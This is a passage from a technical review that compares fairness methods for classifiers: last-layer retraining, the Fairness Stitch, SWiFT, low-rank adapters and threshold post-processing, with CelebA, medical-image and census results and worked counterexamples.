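L + α × |L_women − L_men|

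A balanced set has as many women as men, so L is the mean of their two losses. The formula then simplifies to

(½ + α) × the larger loss + (½ − α) × the smaller loss

When α is below ½, this is a weighted average that favours the worse-off sex. When α is above ½, the smaller loss has a negative weight, so training can lower the total by making predictions worse for the better-off sex. For example, if the loss is 0.2 for women and 0.4 for men, the total at α = 1 is 0.5. If the women's loss rises to 0.4 and the men's stays the same, the total falls to 0.4, although predictions have not improved for either sex.

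For max-min fairness, it minimises the largest of four losses:

max ( L_blond women, L_blond men, L_non-blond women, L_non-blond men )

This objective replaces the average loss entirely, so it has no α. It also can't reward levelling down. Cherepanova and colleagues took the maximum over the two sexes instead. Blond men make up only 2% of the men in CelebA's training images, so their errors would hardly affect that maximum.

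### What the equalized odds penalty measures

M divides the number of missed blond women by the number of all women, whereas a false negative rate would divide it by the number of blond women. F and M are therefore not differences in false positive and false negative rates, though they look like them and their names in the literature suggest they are. The formula goes back to *FNNC*, a 2020 paper by Padala and Gujar on training small neural networks under fairness constraints. Cherepanova and colleagues and Mao and colleagues both print it with the same denominators.

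On a balanced set, the choice of denominator hardly matters. Suppose the set has 100 women and 100 men, half of each group is blond, and the predictions are treated as certain. If the model misses 10% of the blond women and 40% of the blond men, it misses 5 women and 20 men. Dividing by all 100 people in each group gives M = |0.05 − 0.20| = 0.15, half of the true difference of 0.30. F is also halved, so doubling α makes up for it.

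On unbalanced data, the penalty has a different target. In CelebA's validation set, 2,874 of 11,409 women are blond (25.2%), but only 182 of 8,458 men (2.2%). The formula becomes

M = | 0.252 × women's miss rate − 0.0215 × men's miss rate |

The miss-rate term, M, is zero when the women's miss rate is about 8.5% of the men's. A model that misses 60% of blond men and 5.1% of blond women therefore incurs almost no penalty from it. Equalized odds requires equal miss rates, but if the model missed 30% of both groups, M would be 0.069. The false positive term has a milder version of the same problem and is zero when the women's rate is about 31% higher than the men's.

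The penalty as printed makes sense with balanced data, as in FDR, but can favour unequal error rates without balanced data. The experiments may have used a different form. Mao and colleagues released their code separately, and it could easily divide by the numbers of blond and non-blond people instead.

### The hair-only test

To support their claim about features, Mao and colleagues cut the hair out of 29,300 CelebA training images and placed it on a grey background. They took the network produced by standard training, retrained its last layer on 107 of these pictures from each group, and tested it on the remaining 28,872. Worst-group accuracy was 0.863, whereas the same network with its original last layer had scored 0.268 on ordinary test photographs.

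We can't tell how much of the improvement comes from retraining the last layer on a balanced sample and how much comes from using easier images. The hair-only pictures leave out the face, which removes many of the clues to gender. They also come from photographs used to train the network, whereas the 0.268 comes from new photographs.

A better comparison is with a second network, which Mao and colleagues trained on a balanced sample of CelebA and then put through the same hair-only procedure. Its worst-group accuracy was 0.827, slightly below the 0.863 of the network trained on unbalanced data. Training on unbalanced data had evidently not prevented the first network from learning about hair colour. The first network's small lead may be due to having far more photographs to learn from, since the training set contains 1,387 blond men, which limits a balanced sample to 5,548 images.

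The retraining used only 428 pictures for 512 features, yet the new last layer worked on nearly 29,000 other pictures. The features must therefore have represented hair colour in a form that a weighted sum could easily pick up.

### Results against full-network training

In their main comparison, Mao and colleagues tested FDR against an entire ResNet-18 trained with each of the three objectives. The figures are means over twenty runs. "Fitted data" means the training set for the full network and the balanced set for FDR.

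| Objective and measure | Full network, fitted data | Full network, test | FDR, fitted data | FDR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds gap | 0.000 | 0.499 | 0.014 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy gap | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Max-min: worst-group accuracy | 1.000 | 0.393 | 0.874 | 0.781 |

The vanishing penalty is clearest in the full network, which is perfectly fair on the training images but has a fairness gap of one half on new ones. FDR is much fairer on the test set by all three measures, but it still overfits, since its equalized odds gap is about eight times as large on the test set as on the balanced set.

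The gain comes at the expense of overall accuracy:

| Objective | Full network, test accuracy | FDR, test accuracy | Full network, AUC | FDR, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 0.947 | 0.863 | 0.969 | 0.935 |
| Accuracy equality | 0.946 | 0.877 | 0.968 | 0.963 |
| Max-min fairness | 0.941 | 0.882 | 0.969 | 0.962 |

Under the max-min objective, worst-group accuracy rises by 0.388. If blond men are the worst-off group for the full network, as is very likely, FDR correctly labels at least 70 more of the 180 blond men in the test set. Overall accuracy falls by 0.059, which means nearly 1,200 more mistakes among the 19,962 test images. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful the errors are and whom they affect. With two of the objectives, AUC falls by less than 0.01, so the model still ranks people by hair colour almost as well as before, and most of the extra mistakes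 come from where the classification threshold is set.

The other version of the paper reports a slightly different accuracy loss. In that version, FDR has an equalized odds gap of 0.107, compared with the same 0.499 for the full network, and a weighted accuracy of 0.892, compared with 0.914. The gain in fairness is practically the same in both versions, but the size of the accuracy loss depends on how accuracy is averaged over the groups.

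FDR also differs from the full network in more than the number of trainable weights. It uses balanced data, which narrows the gap even without a penalty, and it can draw on validation images. The frozen network may also have fitted its training data less closely. The fully trained networks labelled every training image correctly, while a new last layer on the frozen features misclassified nearly a tenth of the balanced set, even though most images in that set probably came from the training set. Early stopping alone can make a penalty more effective, so part of FDR's advantage may come from comparing it with networks that had memorised their data.

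### Chest X-rays and features from ImageNet

The version with the 0.109 gap also covers CheXpert, the X-ray collection that Cherepanova and colleagues used. Mao and colleagues predicted one condition, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), with sex as the sensitive attribute. They enlarged the test set from 234 images to 16,063, which avoids the uncertainty of the smaller set. The balanced set has 9,231 images per group.

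Here the full network had little unfairness to correct. Its equalized odds gap on the test set was 0.016, against 0.012 for FDR. The full network was slightly fairer on accuracy equality, with a gap of 0.003 against 0.007. FDR clearly performed better. With the max-min objective, worst-group accuracy was 0.763 for FDR against 0.645 for the full network, and overall accuracy was 0.775 against 0.728. But retraining the last layer on unbalanced validation images without any penalty gave an overall accuracy of 0.782, so the gap in overall accuracy reflects overfitting by the full network more than any special benefit of FDR.

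In another experiment, Mao and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, which had never been trained to recognise hair colour, and fitted only a last layer for the CelebA task. They compared it with a last layer fitted to the unbalanced validation set without a penalty.

| Measure on the test set | Ordinary last layer | FDR | FDR's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds gap | 0.463 | 0.071 | 0.821 |
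| Accuracy gap | 0.076 | 0.014 | 0.831 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0.195 | 0.777 | 0.840 |

FDR again made the predictions much fairer, but it lowered overall accuracy by 8.5 to 10.4 percentage points from the ordinary last layer's 0.925.

These results fit poorly with part of the argument. FDR's equalized odds gap was smaller with ImageNet features than with features trained on CelebA (0.071 against 0.109), and its worst-group accuracy was almost the same (0.777 against 0.781). Standard training on the task improved overall accuracy, but FDR made results more even across groups without it, probably because blond hair is easy to recognise from general-purpose features. Dutt and colleagues found medical images a harder case. On CelebA, Mao and colleagues got an even smaller gap than FDR's by retraining an early block of the network instead of the last layer.

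## The case for changing layers below the last one

The smaller gap from an early block casts some doubt on the view that changing the last layer is enough. It is consistent with the opposing view that standard training builds group differences into the features themselves, so reweighting fixed features can remove only part of the unfairness. In *From Data to Fair Decisions*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Tartu, Sulaiman (2026) argues that a network can encode group-dependent information at every level, so correcting only the last layer may limit how fair and accurate the model can become.

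In *SWiFT*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace bias to two places. The feature extractor can mix useful and misleading information in the same features, and the last layer can give misleading features too much weight. Retraining the last layer corrects only the weighting.

### What no last layer can repair

Suppose all the women have long hair and all the men have short hair, and the feature z₁ detects light hair well when the hair is long but not when it is short. As before, z₂ measures how feminine the face looks.

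| | z₁ (light hair) | z₂ (feminine face) |
|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 0.9 | 1 |
| Non-blond women | 0.2 | 1 |
| Blond men | 0.5 | 0 |
| Non-blond men | 0.5 | 0 |

Any last layer computes w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + b. Both kinds of men score 0.5w₁ + b, so the model gives every man the same label. The men's true and false positive rates are therefore both 0 if that label is "not blond" and both 1 if it is "blond". A last layer that classifies the women correctly gives them a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0, so the equalized odds gap is 1 in either case. A last layer can close this gap only by giving every woman the same label as the men, whatever her hair colour. A balanced set or a larger penalty weight does not help, because the features lack the information about men's hair.

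Real features rarely coincide like this. More often, the blond and non-blond examples overlap more for one demographic group than for the other, so retraining the last layer involves a milder version of the same choice.

A last layer can also fail when the features contain the necessary information. Suppose z₁ is 0.2 for blond men and 0.9 for non-blond men, while the women's values stay the same. The weight w₁ must then be positive to classify the women and negative to classify the men, which is impossible in a single weighted sum. A small non-linear network on top of the same frozen features could classify both groups by using z₂ to choose which rule to apply. Poor results from a last layer therefore do not prove that the feature extractor has to change.

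CelebA may be a poor dataset for studying either problem. In the hair-only test, a new last layer did well even on the worst group, so the features contained information about hair colour for all four groups.

### Retraining one block at a time

In an appendix, Mao and colleagues tested retraining other parts of the network. They divided ResNet-18 into an input layer, four blocks of convolutional layers (which detect patterns in small patches of an image) and the last layer. They then retrained one part at a time on the balanced CelebA set with each of the three fairness objectives, keeping the rest frozen. The approach comes from surgical fine-tuning, which adapts a network to new data by updating only selected layers.

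The table shows means over twenty runs on the test set. The last column is for the equalized odds objective, and the counts of trained parameters are for a standard ResNet-18.

| Part retrained | Numbers trained | Equalized odds gap | Accuracy gap | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 9,536 | 0.182 | 0.062 | 0.423 | 0.916 |
| Block 1 | 147,968 | 0.071 | 0.010 | 0.860 | 0.903 |
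| Block 2 | 525,568 | 0.081 | 0.011 | 0.833 | 0.896 |
| Block 3 | 2,099,712 | 0.084 | 0.006 | 0.812 | 0.883 |
| Block 4 | 8,393,728 | 0.135 | 0.010 | 0.770 | 0.883 |
| Last layer | 1,026 | 0.109 | 0.009 | 0.781 | 0.863 |

Changing block 1 gave a smaller equalized odds gap, higher worst-group accuracy and higher accuracy than changing the last layer, with about the same accuracy gap. Changing block 2 or block 3 also gave a smaller equalized odds gap than changing the last layer did. A method that selects the layers automatically reached a gap of 0.096, so it did not find the best block.

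Block 1's lead may be smaller than it looks. In the main comparison in the same version of the paper, last-layer retraining has a worst-group accuracy of 0.803 and an accuracy gap of 0.003, both better than in this table. Compared with those figures, block 1 would still be ahead on worst-group accuracy but behind on the accuracy gap.

The results fit the idea that unfairness starts early in the network, but the number of trained weights could explain part of the pattern. The equalized odds gap grows with that number from block 1 to block 4, as one would expect from overfitting. This can't be the whole explanation, because the input layer and the last layer have the fewest weights and both did worse than block 1. The table has no run that tunes the whole network on the balanced set, so we can't tell how much the freezing contributes.

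### The Fairness Stitch

Sulaiman and Roy (2023) directly challenge last-layer retraining in *The Fairness Stitch*. They claim that freezing the last layer is "necessary and sufficient" for a better balance between fairness and performance. The work also appeared in a journal in 2024 and in Sulaiman's thesis.

Sulaiman and Roy start from a theory of learning in which a network first gains information about the labels and then discards information about the input, most of all in its final layers. They infer that the last layer holds little of the information that causes bias, and that the correction should therefore be made in earlier layers.

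The method has three steps:

1. Train a ResNet-18 with standard training and freeze all of it, including the last layer.
2. Insert a new layer, the stitch, between the feature extractor and the last layer. It takes the 512 features and produces 512 new numbers, each of them a weighted sum of the features plus a constant.
3. Train only the stitch, from random starting weights, on the same kind of balanced set as FDR and with the same fairness objectives. Training lasts 1,000 passes through the data, and the version that does best on validation data is kept.

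The name comes from model stitching, a research technique that joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another to compare what the two networks have learned.

Sulaiman and Roy compared the stitch with their own runs of FDR. The last row gives balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, under the equalized odds objective.

| Test result | CelebA, FDR | CelebA, stitch | UTKFace, FDR | UTKFace, stitch |
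|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds gap | 0.110 | 0.081 | 0.062 | 0.058 |
| Accuracy gap | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 0.016 | 0.0096 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0.800 | 0.811 | 0.739 | 0.744 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.796 | 0.793 |

The stitch scores better on fairness in every comparison, with almost no loss of accuracy. Sulaiman concludes that it matters where a developer applies the fairness penalty.

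### Why the stitch is equivalent to a new last layer

The stitch does not reach any deeper into the network than last-layer retraining does. It receives the same 512 frozen features, and it is linear. Let z be the list of features, S and s the weights and constants of the stitch, and W and b those of the frozen last layer. Then

output of the stitch: u = S·z + s

logits: W·u + b = (W·S)·z + (W·s + b)

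W·S is a table of 2 × 512 numbers, and W·s + b is a pair of constants. Together they have the form of an ordinary last layer.

The opening example shows this on a small scale. The original last layer computed 2z₁ + 1.5z₂ − 2 and gave too much weight to a feminine face. A stitch that leaves z₁ unchanged and replaces z₂ with the constant ⅔ turns this into 2z₁ + 1 − 2, or 2z₁ − 1, the same formula that corrected the error when the last layer was changed.

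The stitch has 512 × 512 + 512 = 262,656 trained numbers, against 1,026 for a last layer, but the additional numbers make no new classifier possible. The stitch can also reproduce any classifier that a retrained last layer can. Let d be the difference between the frozen weights for "blond" and those for "not blond", since only this difference affects the prediction. Setting S = d·vᵀ/|d|² then gives any desired weighted sum v·z, and a suitable s supplies any constant.

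Training the stitch amounts to retraining the last layer with a different learning rate, strength of weight decay and starting weights. Let v now stand for the combined weights that the stitch and the frozen layer apply to the features, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to v. A training step of size η changes S by −η·d·gᵀ, which changes v by −η·|d|²·g. Direct retraining moves v in the same direction, with a different constant in place of |d|².

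The theoretical argument for the stitch has the same problem. If the network discards information before the last layer, the 512 features don't contain it and the stitch can't recover it.

### Where the difference comes from

The drop from 0.110 to 0.081 must come from optimisation, tuning or chance. There are signs of all three.

On the balanced set, FDR had an equalized odds gap of 0.015 and the stitch had 0.026, but on the test set the stitch had the smaller gap. The stitch fitted its training data less closely and generalised better. Sulaiman takes this as evidence that the last layer overfits, which is plausible, but stronger weight decay or earlier stopping might also reduce overfitting in a last layer. Sulaiman and Roy used the same optimiser settings for both methods, but the comparison is still unequal because the frozen weights change how those settings affect the stitch.

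They also set the penalty weight α to 20 for both methods on CelebA. Mao and colleagues, who invented FDR, searched between 0.5 and 10 and chose 2 for FDR with equalized odds, so the baseline ran with ten times their penalty weight.

The differences are small when counted in photographs. If blond men are the worst-off group on CelebA, worst-group accuracies of 0.800 and 0.811 correspond to 144 and 146 correct answers out of 180. A change of 0.029 in the true positive rate for blond men amounts to about five photographs. The accuracy gap is calculated from many more images, but its standard error is about 0.005, so a gap of 0.008 is hard to distinguish from one of 0.0005.

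On UTKFace, Mao and colleagues reported an equalized odds gap of 0.026 and a worst-group accuracy of 0.745 for last-layer retraining, compared with 0.058 and 0.744 for the stitch. The comparison is rough because the two sets of results come from different trained networks and different random splits of the data, but it does not support the claim that the last layer must stay frozen.

Neither the 2023 paper nor the thesis reports repeated runs of the stitch, and Sulaiman lists experiments with several random seeds and confidence intervals as future work. The thesis also leaves tests of other stitch positions for later, and the 2023 paper leaves tests of non-linear stitches. Either change would properly test the idea, because a non-linear stitch could solve the earlier case in which light hair has opposite meanings for men and women, and a stitch lower in the network could change the features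 themselves.

### Tuning the feature extractor first

SWiFT (soft-mask weight fine-tuning), a method by Yan and colleagues, changes the features. It starts from a trained network and a small labelled dataset, which they drew from validation data and balanced between the two demographic groups. The soft mask gives each weight a number between 0 and 1 that limits how far training can move it.

To calculate this number, they measure how strongly the prediction loss and a fairness penalty each respond to a small change in the weight. They rescale both measurements within each layer and combine them:

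mask = tanh(importance for bias / importance for prediction)

The tanh function keeps the result below 1. A weight with a bias importance of 0.8 and a prediction importance of 0.2 gets a mask of almost 1, so training can change it freely. If the two values are reversed, the mask is about 0.24, which shrinks the updates to about a quarter of their size. The penalty compares people with the same true label and divides by the number of such people in each demographic group. This avoids the problem with the denominators in FDR's printed formula.

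Yan and colleagues then tune the network in two steps. They first freeze the last layer and train the feature extractor, with the mask applied and most of the emphasis on fairness. They then freeze the feature extractor, reset to zero the last-layer weights with above-average mask values, and retrain the last layer with most of the emphasis on prediction.

They trained networks on 45,489 images of skin lesions to separate melanoma from other lesions, and on 61,502 chest X-rays to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The tuning sets had about 3,600 images for skin tone, 11,000 for gender in the skin task, 14,950 for gender in the X-ray task and 10,360 for age. All the tests used data from other collections, so they also measure how well a correction works in a new setting.

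The comparison includes last-layer retraining as done by Mao and colleagues. The table shows ResNet-50 results averaged over five data splits.

| Test collection and attribute | AUC, no correction | AUC, last layer | AUC, SWiFT | Equalized odds, no correction | Equalized odds, last layer | Equalized odds, SWiFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick-17k, skin tone | 0.586 | 0.571 | 0.668 | 0.159 | 0.113 | 0.096 |
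| DDI, skin tone | 0.601 | 0.590 | 0.625 | 0.113 | 0.088 | 0.064 |
| Atlas, gender | 0.788 | 0.774 | 0.789 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.010 |
| PAD-UFES-20, gender | 0.717 | 0.701 | 0.728 | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| CheXpert, gender | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| NIH X-rays, gender | 0.785 | 0.786 | 0.791 | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| CheXpert, age | 0.871 | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.051 | 0.056 | 0.025 |
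| NIH X-rays, age | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.792 | 0.078 | 0.081 | 0.062 |

SWiFT matched or beat last-layer retraining in every comparison in the table. Some of its leads are clear, such as the AUC on Fitzpatrick-17k and the age result on CheXpert, where the equalized odds measure had a standard deviation of 0.008 for SWiFT and 0.015 for last-layer retraining. Others are within the noise, such as the difference between 0.113 and 0.096 on Fitzpatrick-17k, which is smaller than SWiFT's standard deviation of 0.026.

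The age result is the best evidence that retraining only the last layer can be insufficient, since doing so left the model slightly less fair on both X-ray collections. However, the result depends partly on the network. With a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert, the measure (lower is fairer) was 0.048 without correction, 0.061 after last-layer retraining and 0.042 after SWiFT. Last-layer retraining again made the model less fair, but SWiFT's improvement was smaller than its standard deviation of 0.011.

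The largest gain in AUC came where the original network was weakest. Its AUC of 0.586 on Fitzpatrick-17k is not far above random guessing, so its features probably gave the last layer little useful information about these lesions. Yan and colleagues similarly argue that last-layer retraining needs features that already capture the disease and separate it from the sensitive attribute. Dutt and colleagues' results on medical images, using frozen features learned from everyday photographs, are consistent with this explanation.

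### What each step of SWiFT contributes

Yan and colleagues also ran the two steps separately.

| Steps used | AUC, Fitzpatrick-17k | Equalized odds, Fitzpatrick-17k | AUC, Atlas | Equalized odds, Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.586 | 0.159 | 0.788 | 0.031 |
| Feature extractor only | 0.605 | 0.125 | 0.787 | 0.021 |
| Last layer only | 0.586 | 0.146 | 0.788 | 0.019 |
| Both | 0.668 | 0.096 | 0.789 | 0.010 |

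For skin tone, changing the feature extractor helped more than changing the last layer. For gender on Atlas, the two changes helped about equally. Combining them worked best in both cases, as one would expect if bias arises in both the feature extractor and the last layer.

The last-layer step is a weak proxy for last-layer retraining in general, though. It puts little emphasis on fairness, and its result of 0.146 on Fitzpatrick-17k is worse than the separate last-layer baseline's 0.113. That baseline may itself be undertrained. SWiFT's schedule for skin lesions was only 20 passes at a learning rate of 0.0001, which could easily be too little training for a last layer that starts from scratch. Mao and colleagues tuned FDR for 500 to 1,500 full-batch steps at a rate at least ten times higher.

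The masks also suggest where the bias lies. For skin tone, their values were highest in the early and middle layers, which respond to simple properties such as colour. For age in X-rays, they were highest in the last group of convolutional layers. The best layer to change may therefore depend on the task, and block 1's success with hair colour may not carry over.

### Small added modules

Large pretrained networks offer a compromise between tuning a whole network and tuning only its last layer. Developers can freeze the original weights and train small modules inside the network. Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, use low-rank adaptation, which adds to a frozen table of weights W₀ the product of two much thinner tables:

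W = W₀ + B·Aᵀ

If W₀ is a 768 × 768 matrix and the two thin matrices have 8 columns each, training changes 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. These changes come before further non-linear layers, so unlike a stitching layer placed just before the last layer, they can produce features that the original network did not have.

The experiments deal with a developer who has task labels but may not see sensitive attributes, and an auditor who has the attributes. The two exchange only trained modules. On CelebA and UTKFace, with an image network of 86 million weights, Kamalaruban and colleagues compared three ways of using the auditor's module against ordinary low-rank tuning:

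- Subtracting a module that had learned to predict the sensitive attribute gave no clear benefit.
- Adversarial training, in which one module works to make the attribute hard to predict, improved some fairness measures in some cases.
- A penalty meant to keep the task module unrelated to the attribute module consistently reduced bias and kept or improved performance on the task.

The printed formula for that penalty may contain a misprint. As written, the penalty is smallest when the product of the two modules' tables is the identity matrix, but unrelated (orthogonal) tables would have a product of zero.

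*FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) attaches two sets of small modules to every layer of a frozen transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. One set learns the task and the other learns the sensitive attribute. The method adds random noise to the attribute modules' output, joins the result to the task modules' output and passes both to the classifier. The training loss also includes a demographic parity penalty and terms that push the two outputs apart. On two face datasets and one dataset of written biographies, the sensitive attribute became harder to predict from the resulting features, fairness improved and task performance stayed competitive. The noise is still added when the model is in use, so two runs on the same photograph can give slightly different scores.

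Both studies show that small changes inside a network can improve fairness, but they don't establish whether those changes are necessary. That would require a comparison with a well-tuned last layer on the same frozen network.

### The reply from overfitting

Tuning more weights brings back some of the risk of overfitting. Defenders of last-layer retraining can point to the skin-tone experiments, where Yan and colleagues also tuned a whole ResNet-50 on balanced data with a fairness penalty and no mask. The fully tuned network's equalized odds measure was 0.123 on Fitzpatrick-17k and 0.128 on DDI, compared with 0.113 and 0.088 when only the last layer was retrained. AUC also tended to fall as SWiFT's tuning went on, which Yan and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset.

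In the age experiments, by contrast, tuning the whole network did better than tuning the last layer, scoring 0.044 against 0.056 on CheXpert and 0.071 against 0.081 on the NIH X-rays. The number of trained weights is thus only a rough guide to the risk. The stitch has 256 times as many weights as a last layer but can represent exactly the same classifiers, and block 1 has 144 times as many but did better on new photographs.

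Comparing results on the fitted data and on new data gives a better indication of whether errors come from the frozen features or from overfitting. With the max-min objective on CelebA, FDR's worst-group accuracy was imperfect on the balanced set used for fitting and lower still on the test set. The errors on the balanced set may reflect a limit of the frozen features, which changing deeper layers could remove. The further drop on the test set is overfitting, for which more images or stronger regularisation is the safer remedy.

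## The case for adjusting the outputs and leaving the weights alone

Advocates of output post-processing consider retraining any layer unnecessary if the network already ranks people well within each demographic group, since only the decision threshold is then wrong. In the two-feature example, the original last layer computed the score 2z₁ + 1.5z₂ − 2. Suppose z₂ is 1 for women and 0 for men, and the model labels women blond if their score is above 0.5 and men blond if their score is above −1. Both rules then reduce to 2z₁ − 1 > 0, the same formula the corrected last layer used.

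### How to find the thresholds

The method of Hardt and colleagues needs examples with scores, true labels and sensitive attributes. For each demographic group, the developer lowers the threshold from the highest score to the lowest and plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at each threshold, which gives a curve for that group.

For equal opportunity, the developer picks a target true positive rate, finds the threshold that achieves it in each group and adds up the loss from the errors. A simple search over targets then gives the pair of thresholds with the lowest total loss.

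Equalized odds is stricter because both groups must be at the same point in the plot. Suppose the scores in each of the four subgroups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages are 0 for non-blond women, 2 for blond women, −1 for non-blond men and 1 for blond men.

| Thresholds | Women, false positives | Women, true positives | Men, false positives | Men, true positives |
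|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for everyone | 0.159 | 0.841 | 0.023 | 0.500 |
| 1 for women, 0 for men | 0.159 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.841 |

With the same threshold for men and women, the equalized odds gap is 0.341. Lowering the men's threshold by 1 removes the gap, because the men's scores are the women's scores shifted down by 1.

### Why exact equalized odds may need a coin toss

Now suppose the average score of blond men is 0 instead of 1, so that the scores of blond and non-blond men overlap more. The men's curve then lies below the women's except at its ends, where the model labels either everyone or no one blond. Away from those ends, no pair of fixed thresholds gives both sexes the same two error rates. Thresholds of 1 for women and −1 for men still achieve equal opportunity, but they label half of the non-blond men blond, compared with 16% of the non-blond women.

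Hardt and colleagues solve the problem by making the better-served group's predictions partly random. If half of the people are blond and both kinds of error are weighted equally, the best threshold for men is −0.5, with a true positive rate of 0.691 and a false positive rate of 0.309. The model can match these rates for women by labelling those who score above 2.27 blond and those below −0.27 not blond, and tossing a fair coin for those in between.

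That coin toss decides the label for 59% of the women. Their error rate rises from 16% to 31%, and the men gain nothing. Hardt and colleagues consider this a useful incentive, since a developer can improve the result only by building a better predictor for the group the model predicts worst. But the adjustment also levels down, and it can give different labels to two women with identical scores.

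Accepting a small equalized odds gap reduces the damage. With a gap of 0.05, the women's error rate in this example is 26%. With a gap of 0.15, the developer can keep the best fixed threshold for each sex and no longer needs the coin toss.

### Why a good score is enough

The theoretical case for thresholds starts from an ideal score, the true probability that a person has the positive label, given their features and sensitive attribute. Hardt and colleagues prove that, among classifiers that satisfy equalized odds, one that uses only this score and the attribute is as accurate as any other.

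The proof constructs a new rule from an arbitrary fair classifier. Suppose a woman's true probability of being blond is 0.7. The new rule replaces her photograph with that of a randomly chosen woman with the same probability and gives her the label that the fair classifier assigns to the substitute. Among women with a probability of 0.7, the photograph contains no further information about the true label, so the substitution leaves all the error rates unchanged. The new rule is therefore as fair and accurate as the original classifier, but it uses only the score and the sex.

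Real scores are not ideal, so Hardt and colleagues also bound the cost of using an imperfect one:

expected loss after correction ≤ expected loss of the best fair classifier + 2√2 × d

The quantity d is the largest difference, over all thresholds and all four groups, between the share of people above a threshold under the real score and the share under the ideal one. If d is 0.01 and each mistake has a loss of 1, the correction adds at most 0.028 to the expected loss. Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so a developer cannot calculate d.

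Moving the thresholds cannot correct a network that ranks the members of a rare group badly, because it does not reorder people within a group. Overconfidence alone does no harm, since stretching all the scores towards 0 and 1 leaves their order unchanged and a developer can move the thresholds to compensate.

### Two counterexamples

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed cases where correcting the outputs fails badly. Suppose half of all loan applicants repay. Predicting that applicants with a good payment record will repay and the others will default is correct 80% of the time. Predicting that applicants in demographic group 1 will repay and those in group 0 will default is correct 90% of the time. Among applicants with the same outcome, payment record and group are independent.

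A classifier trained only to minimise the number of mistakes predicts repayment for everyone in group 1 and default for everyone in group 0, and it is wrong 10% of the time. Because its output depends only on the group, predictions adjusted from it to satisfy equalized odds can do no better than chance, but a classifier that used only the payment record would satisfy equalized odds exactly, with an error rate of 20%.

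This failure disappears if the model outputs probabilities instead of labels:

| Applicant | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|
| Group 1, good record | 0.973 |
| Group 1, bad record | 0.692 |
| Group 0, good record | 0.308 |
| Group 0, bad record | 0.027 |

Thresholds of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 recover the payment record perfectly.

This remedy fails in the other counterexample, where a linear model may use only one feature. Training selects the group as that feature, even when the objective rewards accurate probabilities. The payment record then has no effect on the score, so no threshold can recover the information it held. A neural network could fail in a similar way if standard training led it to rely on gender and discard evidence about hair colour. The hair-only test suggests that the features of a CelebA network keep this evidence, but doesn't show how much of it reaches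 the final score.

Woodworth and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be part of training, but their procedure also corrects the classifier's outputs. It trains the classifier under an approximate fairness constraint on half of the data, then uses the other half for the correction.

### Eleven thousand models on tabular data

Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that two mistakes biased earlier comparisons against thresholds.

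Suppose a model trained with a fairness method has an accuracy of 80% and an equalized odds gap of 0.05, while adjusting the thresholds on another model gives 78% and a gap of zero. This comparison doesn't show that the fairness method loses less accuracy, because it was allowed a larger gap and its underlying scores may have been better from the start.

Cruz and Hardt deal with the difference in gaps by calculating the best thresholds for any chosen tolerance, which they formulate as a linear program. For the difference in scores they introduce "unprocessing", which takes a model trained for fairness and chooses the group thresholds that make it as accurate as possible, with no fairness requirement. This reveals how good its scores are. The full comparison has five steps:

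1. Train 1,000 models on each dataset, with 50 random settings for each of 20 methods. The methods are four standard learners, including neural networks and gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees), and their pairings with five fairness methods.
2. Unprocess every model on validation data.
3. Select the single model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing.
4. Calculate thresholds for that model at every tolerated equalized odds gap, in steps of 0.01.
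5. Compare the results on test data with all 1,000 models as originally trained.

The main experiments use US census survey data to predict income, commuting time, public health insurance, change of address and employment. Each of these five tasks includes 0.6 to 2.3 million people and four racial groups. Further tests with two racial groups and with medical expenditure data bring the total number of models to 11,000.

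In every case, the selected model with thresholds applied matched or beat all the other models at every gap size, within 95% confidence intervals. This also held when Cruz and Hardt compared only models based on gradient boosting.

Fairness methods still contributed, since the selected model had been trained with one on three of the five census tasks. Cruz and Hardt attribute this to the method finding more accurate scores, not a better way of trading accuracy for fairness. Adjusting thresholds also requires accurate scores, and the selected model was based on gradient boosting in all five tasks.

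Cruz and Hardt did not study images or text, which they leave to future work. They suggest that thresholds do well on tabular data because gradient boosting comes close to the true probabilities there. They also did not test last-layer retraining, so their results don't show whether retraining beats thresholds on CelebA.

### Where thresholds do harm

Results from more recent tests on tabular data are less uniform. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied one widely used threshold tool in eight evaluations, in areas including criminal justice, lending and health care. The tool reduced disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where the original demographic parity gap was above 0.2, but made it worse in 3 of the 4 cases where the gap was below 0.05.

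All five failures among the high-disparity cases reversed under one of two checks, a minimum group size or thresholds fitted to held-out data. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) also shows why held-out data matters. A decision tree trained under a fairness constraint on the Adult income data had no gap in true positive rates on its training data, but a gap of 8.8 percentage points on test data. Thresholds fitted to held-out data left a gap of 1.1 points with the same test accuracy, 81%.

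The tool also chose between thresholds at random, so Narla got different results from otherwise identical runs until fixing the random seed. A fixed seed makes an audit repeatable, but the decisions for individuals remain arbitrary.

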